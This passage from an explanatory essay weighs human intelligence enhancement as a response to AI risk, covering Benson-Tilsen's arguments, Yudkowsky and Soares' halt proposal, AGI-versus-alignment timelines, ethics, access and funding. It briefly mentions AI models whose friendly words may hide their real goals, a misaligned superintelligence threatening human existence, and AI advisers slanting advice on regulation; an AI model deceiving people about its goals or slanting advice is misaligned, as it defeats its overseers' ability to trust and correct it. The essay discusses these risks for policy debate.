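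His most persuasive argument is that good outcomes usually require more understanding than bad ones. Anyone can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next. Similarly, building an AI that causes havoc is easier than building one that reliably helps people. Someone who only wants to build a powerful AI can learn from many failures, but someone who wants to build a safe superintelligence may get only one attempt. Extra intelligence should therefore be especially valuable for safety, where people can't rely on trial and error.

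Benson-Tilsen also expects smarter people to make the world richer, and argues that there would be less reason to risk building AGI if millions of geniuses were already curing diseases. He speculates that some gifted children go into AI because schools and other children treat them badly, and that a richer society with more gifted children would look after them better. He says such treatment could explain 4 per cent of AI careers or 40 per cent. One forum commenter was unconvinced by the economic argument. The commenter thinks developers are pursuing AGI because they believe they can build it and that it will be cheaper than people and arrive sooner, not because they fear a shortage of geniuses.

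Another hope is that smarter AI researchers would see the danger for themselves. Someone who understands exponential growth can be alarmed by the first thousand cases of a new disease, while others wait until the hospitals are full. Benson-Tilsen thinks people find it harder to deceive themselves about a danger they understand in concrete detail. Researchers who ignore warnings can now tell themselves that the critics don't understand AI, but that would be harder if many obviously smarter people agreed with the critics.

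The idea that enhanced people would make the future safer assumes that they would agree about the dangers. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio have warned that AI could cause human extinction, while LeCun has dismissed the idea. Their disagreement doesn't seem to come from a difference in intelligence.

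### Would smarter people build dangerous AI sooner?

The main argument against enhancement is that many enhanced people would go into AI research. The field offers high salaries, status and difficult puzzles, and it already attracts many of the most able graduates despite widespread warnings about AI. Benson-Tilsen accepts that this is a real drawback, but replies in the first essay that people will need more brainpower to fix a society that steers its cleverest members into dangerous work. He also suspects some critics of insincerity, because anyone who really believed that society turns ability into harm should be trying to find out why, but their argument could be right even if they are insincere.

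The effect depends on which kind of research speeds up most. Suppose that, at today's pace, AGI is 30 years away and a solution to alignment is 40 years away. In the table, enhancement makes researchers in both fields twice as productive.

| Scenario | AGI arrives after | Solution to alignment arrives after |
|---|---|---|
| No enhancement | 30 years | 40 years |
| Both fields twice as fast from the start | 15 years | 20 years |
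| Both fields twice as fast from year 29 | 29.5 years | 34.5 years |
| The same, with AGI research halted | Not while the halt lasts | 34.5 years |

If both fields gain equally, AGI still comes before alignment is solved, and it comes sooner than it would without enhancement. The order in the second row would reverse only if enhancement sped up alignment research by over a third more than it sped up AGI research. The enhanced researchers in the third row are children conceived now, who arrive too late to change much. A faster solution to alignment is clearly an improvement only with a halt. The numbers are invented, but the order would be the same whenever AGI is closer than alignment and both fields gain equally.

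Benson-Tilsen gives several reasons why alignment might gain less:

- **Feedback:** people who want to make AI more capable can see what current systems can't do, try something and find out whether it worked. Many alignment problems may appear only in an AI that is already dangerous.
- **Combining ideas:** a new training method can work with many existing designs. Progress in alignment often means discovering that a whole class of solutions fails, which leaves researchers with less to build on.
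- **Dividing the work:** researchers have to understand most of the known obstacles before they can contribute to alignment, so adding people helps less.
- **Other traits:** alignment also demands patience, humility and a habit of looking for ways things could go wrong, and IQ tests measure none of these.

He concludes that alignment benefits most from a few extremely able people, while AI development also benefits from many people who are only somewhat more able. If so, weak amplification could be worse than none, and a programme would have to reach strong amplification quickly to do much good.

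A halt would avoid the race, but enhancement might make the halt harder to maintain. Benson-Tilsen distinguishes "Red" AI research, which scales up proven methods with huge amounts of computing power, from "Blue" research, which looks for new ideas. Governments can find large data centres by their chips and electricity use, but they would struggle to find a few theorists with ordinary computers. Enhancement would speed up Blue research more because it depends more on brilliant ideas, and one of those ideas could eventually allow people to build AGI without a data centre. The enhanced researchers whom Yudkowsky and Soares want to work on alignment during a halt could therefore shorten the halt.

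The people who have to enforce the halt would gain less from enhancement. Officials need time to understand the danger and negotiate treaties, and most of them are already adults, whom genetic methods can't help. Benson-Tilsen compares the possible outcome to tax evasion or film piracy, where people can find loopholes faster than regulators can close them.

People also disagree about how much time is left. A reader of the 2026 forum post *New cause area human intelligence amplification* objected that AGI might arrive before enhanced children could become researchers. The post had looked 40 or 50 years ahead and argued that getting enhancement ten years sooner would still reduce the risk. In the comments on *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen guessed that with $200 million to $1 billion, laboratories might develop strong genetic methods in 5 or 10 years, but the children would then have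 to grow up. Another reader guessed that the whole process would take about 50 years.

### Cleverness without judgment

Benson-Tilsen also worries about raising IQ without raising wisdom. He compares this to suddenly giving a three-year-old an adult's strength, which would be disastrous unless she also had an adult's self-control. Genetic methods can only select for what researchers can measure, and researchers have a good test for IQ but not for wisdom.

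One reader thought recent history supported this worry. They estimated that about 11 million people have an IQ above 145, later revised to several million. AI risk has been in the news for years, but almost none of these people work on reducing it. The mathematician Terence Tao, for example, does not. The reader concluded that intelligence has little to do with strategic competence, meaning the ability to notice what matters most and act on it. If so, enhancement could add new dangers without making people better at dealing with them.

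The example is less decisive than it seems, because a clever person might have considered the danger and judged it small, or decided that someone else was better placed to help. Benson-Tilsen is still thinking about how enhancement would affect strategic competence, but he guesses that strategic competence requires both high intelligence and some rare traits that nobody has identified. People with those traits would achieve much more with a higher IQ, while others could partly make up for lacking them, but only with great effort. He therefore also wants research into those traits and into how to raise enhanced children.

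### Would enhanced people keep human values?

Yudkowsky and Soares describe people as "pre-aligned". A child is born with a human brain and grows up with human emotions, and the cleverest people seem to have much the same basic concern for others as everyone else. AI developers have no such starting point, and a model's kind words may not reflect its goals. A modestly enhanced person would be much easier for others to understand than an AI.

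The comparison with AI favours people, but only for modest changes. *If Anyone Builds It* recommends raising intelligence slowly, choosing people who are already visibly altruistic, and stopping once they can design a safe AI. These people wouldn't have to keep their minds stable while becoming millions of times larger. An explosion would remove this protection, because it involves many rounds of enhancement and each generation would shape the next. A change in values too small to notice in one round could become very large after twenty. One forum commenter thinks that turning a person into a superintelligence would take a theory of alignment as good as the one needed to build a superintelligent machine.

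Values could also change in a limited programme. Benson-Tilsen notes that parents who choose a controversial technology may be unusually confident or indifferent to social norms, and may pass these traits on. Children who know they are enhanced may think that rules don't apply to them, and may become bitter if others persecute them. Adults might also struggle to teach, support or catch out a child far cleverer than they are. And many genetic variants affect more than one trait, so selecting for IQ might alter temperament too. Researchers could partly check this now by comparing the personalities of people who carry more or fewer of the variants linked to higher IQ.

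An enhanced person wouldn't have to be as strange as an AI to be dangerous. Ordinary ambition combined with extraordinary abilities might be enough. But people differ, so a group can often spot a member's mistakes, whereas a flaw in an AI's values is present in every copy. This advantage shrinks if the enhanced people all come from the same programme and grow up together. Benson-Tilsen expects that such a community might share errors and fail to correct them.

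### Who would be enhanced first?

The first users would probably be rich, because ranking embryos is already expensive and newer methods would presumably cost more at first. Benson-Tilsen thinks genetic methods should become available to everyone once the expensive early stages are over, partly because parents also want them to prevent disease. He expects wide access to make society safer, because most people don't want anyone to build dangerous AI, and a more capable majority could regulate the few who do. But if cheap access came ten years after the first use, the first enhanced children would begin their careers ten years before the rest.

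A small enhanced group could dominate other people only if the gains were very large. About 250,000 people alive today should score at least 4 standard deviations (SDs) above average in intelligence, so another thousand would increase their number by only 0.4 per cent. A thousand people at 7 SDs would have no equals outside their group, but they would still need sleep, money and allies, and they couldn't copy themselves as an AI could. The cleverest people alive today don't run the world, which is somewhat reassuring but also gives us less reason to expect that enhanced people could persuade the world to stop building AI.

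Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people have good reason to worry about a power grab. To prevent one, they would rely on altruistic members, slow enhancement and an institution with well-designed incentives. They consider these problems easier than controlling a machine whose motives nobody understands. But the genetic methods that look strongest work on embryos, and nobody can tell whether an embryo will become an altruistic person. An institution could choose among the children once they had grown up, but the ones it rejected would be just as clever. Benson-Tilsen doesn't rely on choosing good people, because he thinks restricting access would be largely impractical, ethically dubious and likely to cause serious conflict.

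Wide access creates a different problem, because people may feel unable to refuse. If most children in a class had gained 15 IQ points, a child without the gain would find it harder to get into university, even if her parents preferred that nobody used the technology. Countries could face the same pressure. Benson-Tilsen warns that a government might force its citizens to use enhancement and then force them into AI research. A government that feared a rival's enhanced population might also develop AGI faster to avoid falling behind.

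The children can't consent either. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued in *The Future of Human Nature* that people whose genes were chosen by someone else might no longer see themselves as the sole authors of their lives. Defenders such as Julian Savulescu reply that parents should choose the child they expect to have the best life, and that no embryo consents to its genes. This reply is more convincing for parents who want a healthy, capable child than for a programme meant to produce alignment researchers. A child who knew that her parents expected her to save the world might not feel free to become a musician, even though she would be. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that there are ethical problems but would weigh them against the risk of extinction.

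### Could AI advisers do the job sooner?

If the world mainly needs better decisions, AI might help people make them without changing their brains. Cosmos Institute's *Announcing 80 new Cosmos grantees* describes grants for AI projects that help people practise judgment. In one project, AI delegates will negotiate how to spend a real fund, to test how deliberation affects judgment.

The main advantage of AI advisers is that today's officials and voters, whom genetic enhancement would leave behind, could use them. An official comparing 40 drafts of a treaty could get help now. If the main obstacles to controlling AI are paperwork, explanation and slow negotiation, AI advisers could provide much of the benefit of enhancement decades before an enhanced child finished school.

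They are less promising for alignment itself. An official can check a summary of a treaty against the text, but Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that anyone could check an AI's solution to alignment. Good advice also doesn't guarantee good decisions. In the medical trials described earlier, people often did worse with a language model than the model did alone. Officials who relied on AI for years might also lose the skill to notice its mistakes, and the company that supplied it could slant its advice on AI regulation. Still, advocates of a halt could use today's AI to help bring one about, since that wouldn't require a more capable model.

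Other people think that neither a halt nor enhancement is necessary. *It's Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously*, by alont, criticises the AI policy writer Dean Ball for treating techno-optimism as a duty. As alont describes Ball's view, building and using tools is what sets humans apart. They mostly disagree about whether a misaligned superintelligence could threaten human existence. If it couldn't, a fifty-year halt would delay cures and economic growth for nothing. Enhancement might still be worthwhile for its ordinary benefits, but it wouldn't be urgent. Yudkowsky and Soares don't ask everyone to accept enhancement, and they say that people who disagree about it can still work together to stop AI development.

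### Who pays for the work?

Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants. In 2026 the fund held its first grant round for human self-enhancement and empowerment, which it describes as a way for people to keep pace with AI economically and ecologically. It invited research on both the technology and the ethics of using it. The fund planned to give $2–4 million in this round, about a tenth of what it expected to distribute that year. Benson-Tilsen is one of the advisers who recommend grants, though he doesn't make the final decisions. The fund expected to announce the results by the end of November 2026, but none seem to have appeared by 4 December.

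Tallinn's money had already gone to related work. In its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $667,000 for Ovelle Bio, a start-up trying to grow human eggs in the laboratory. That was about 2 per cent of the round's $34.33 million total, most of which went to organisations working on AI. Shapira points out in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* that Tallinn is also among the largest shareholders in Anthropic. Some of the money for an alternative to AI may therefore come from Anthropic's success.

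At $2–4 million a year, it would take 50 to 500 years to spend the $200 million to $1 billion that Benson-Tilsen suggested for developing strong genetic enhancement.
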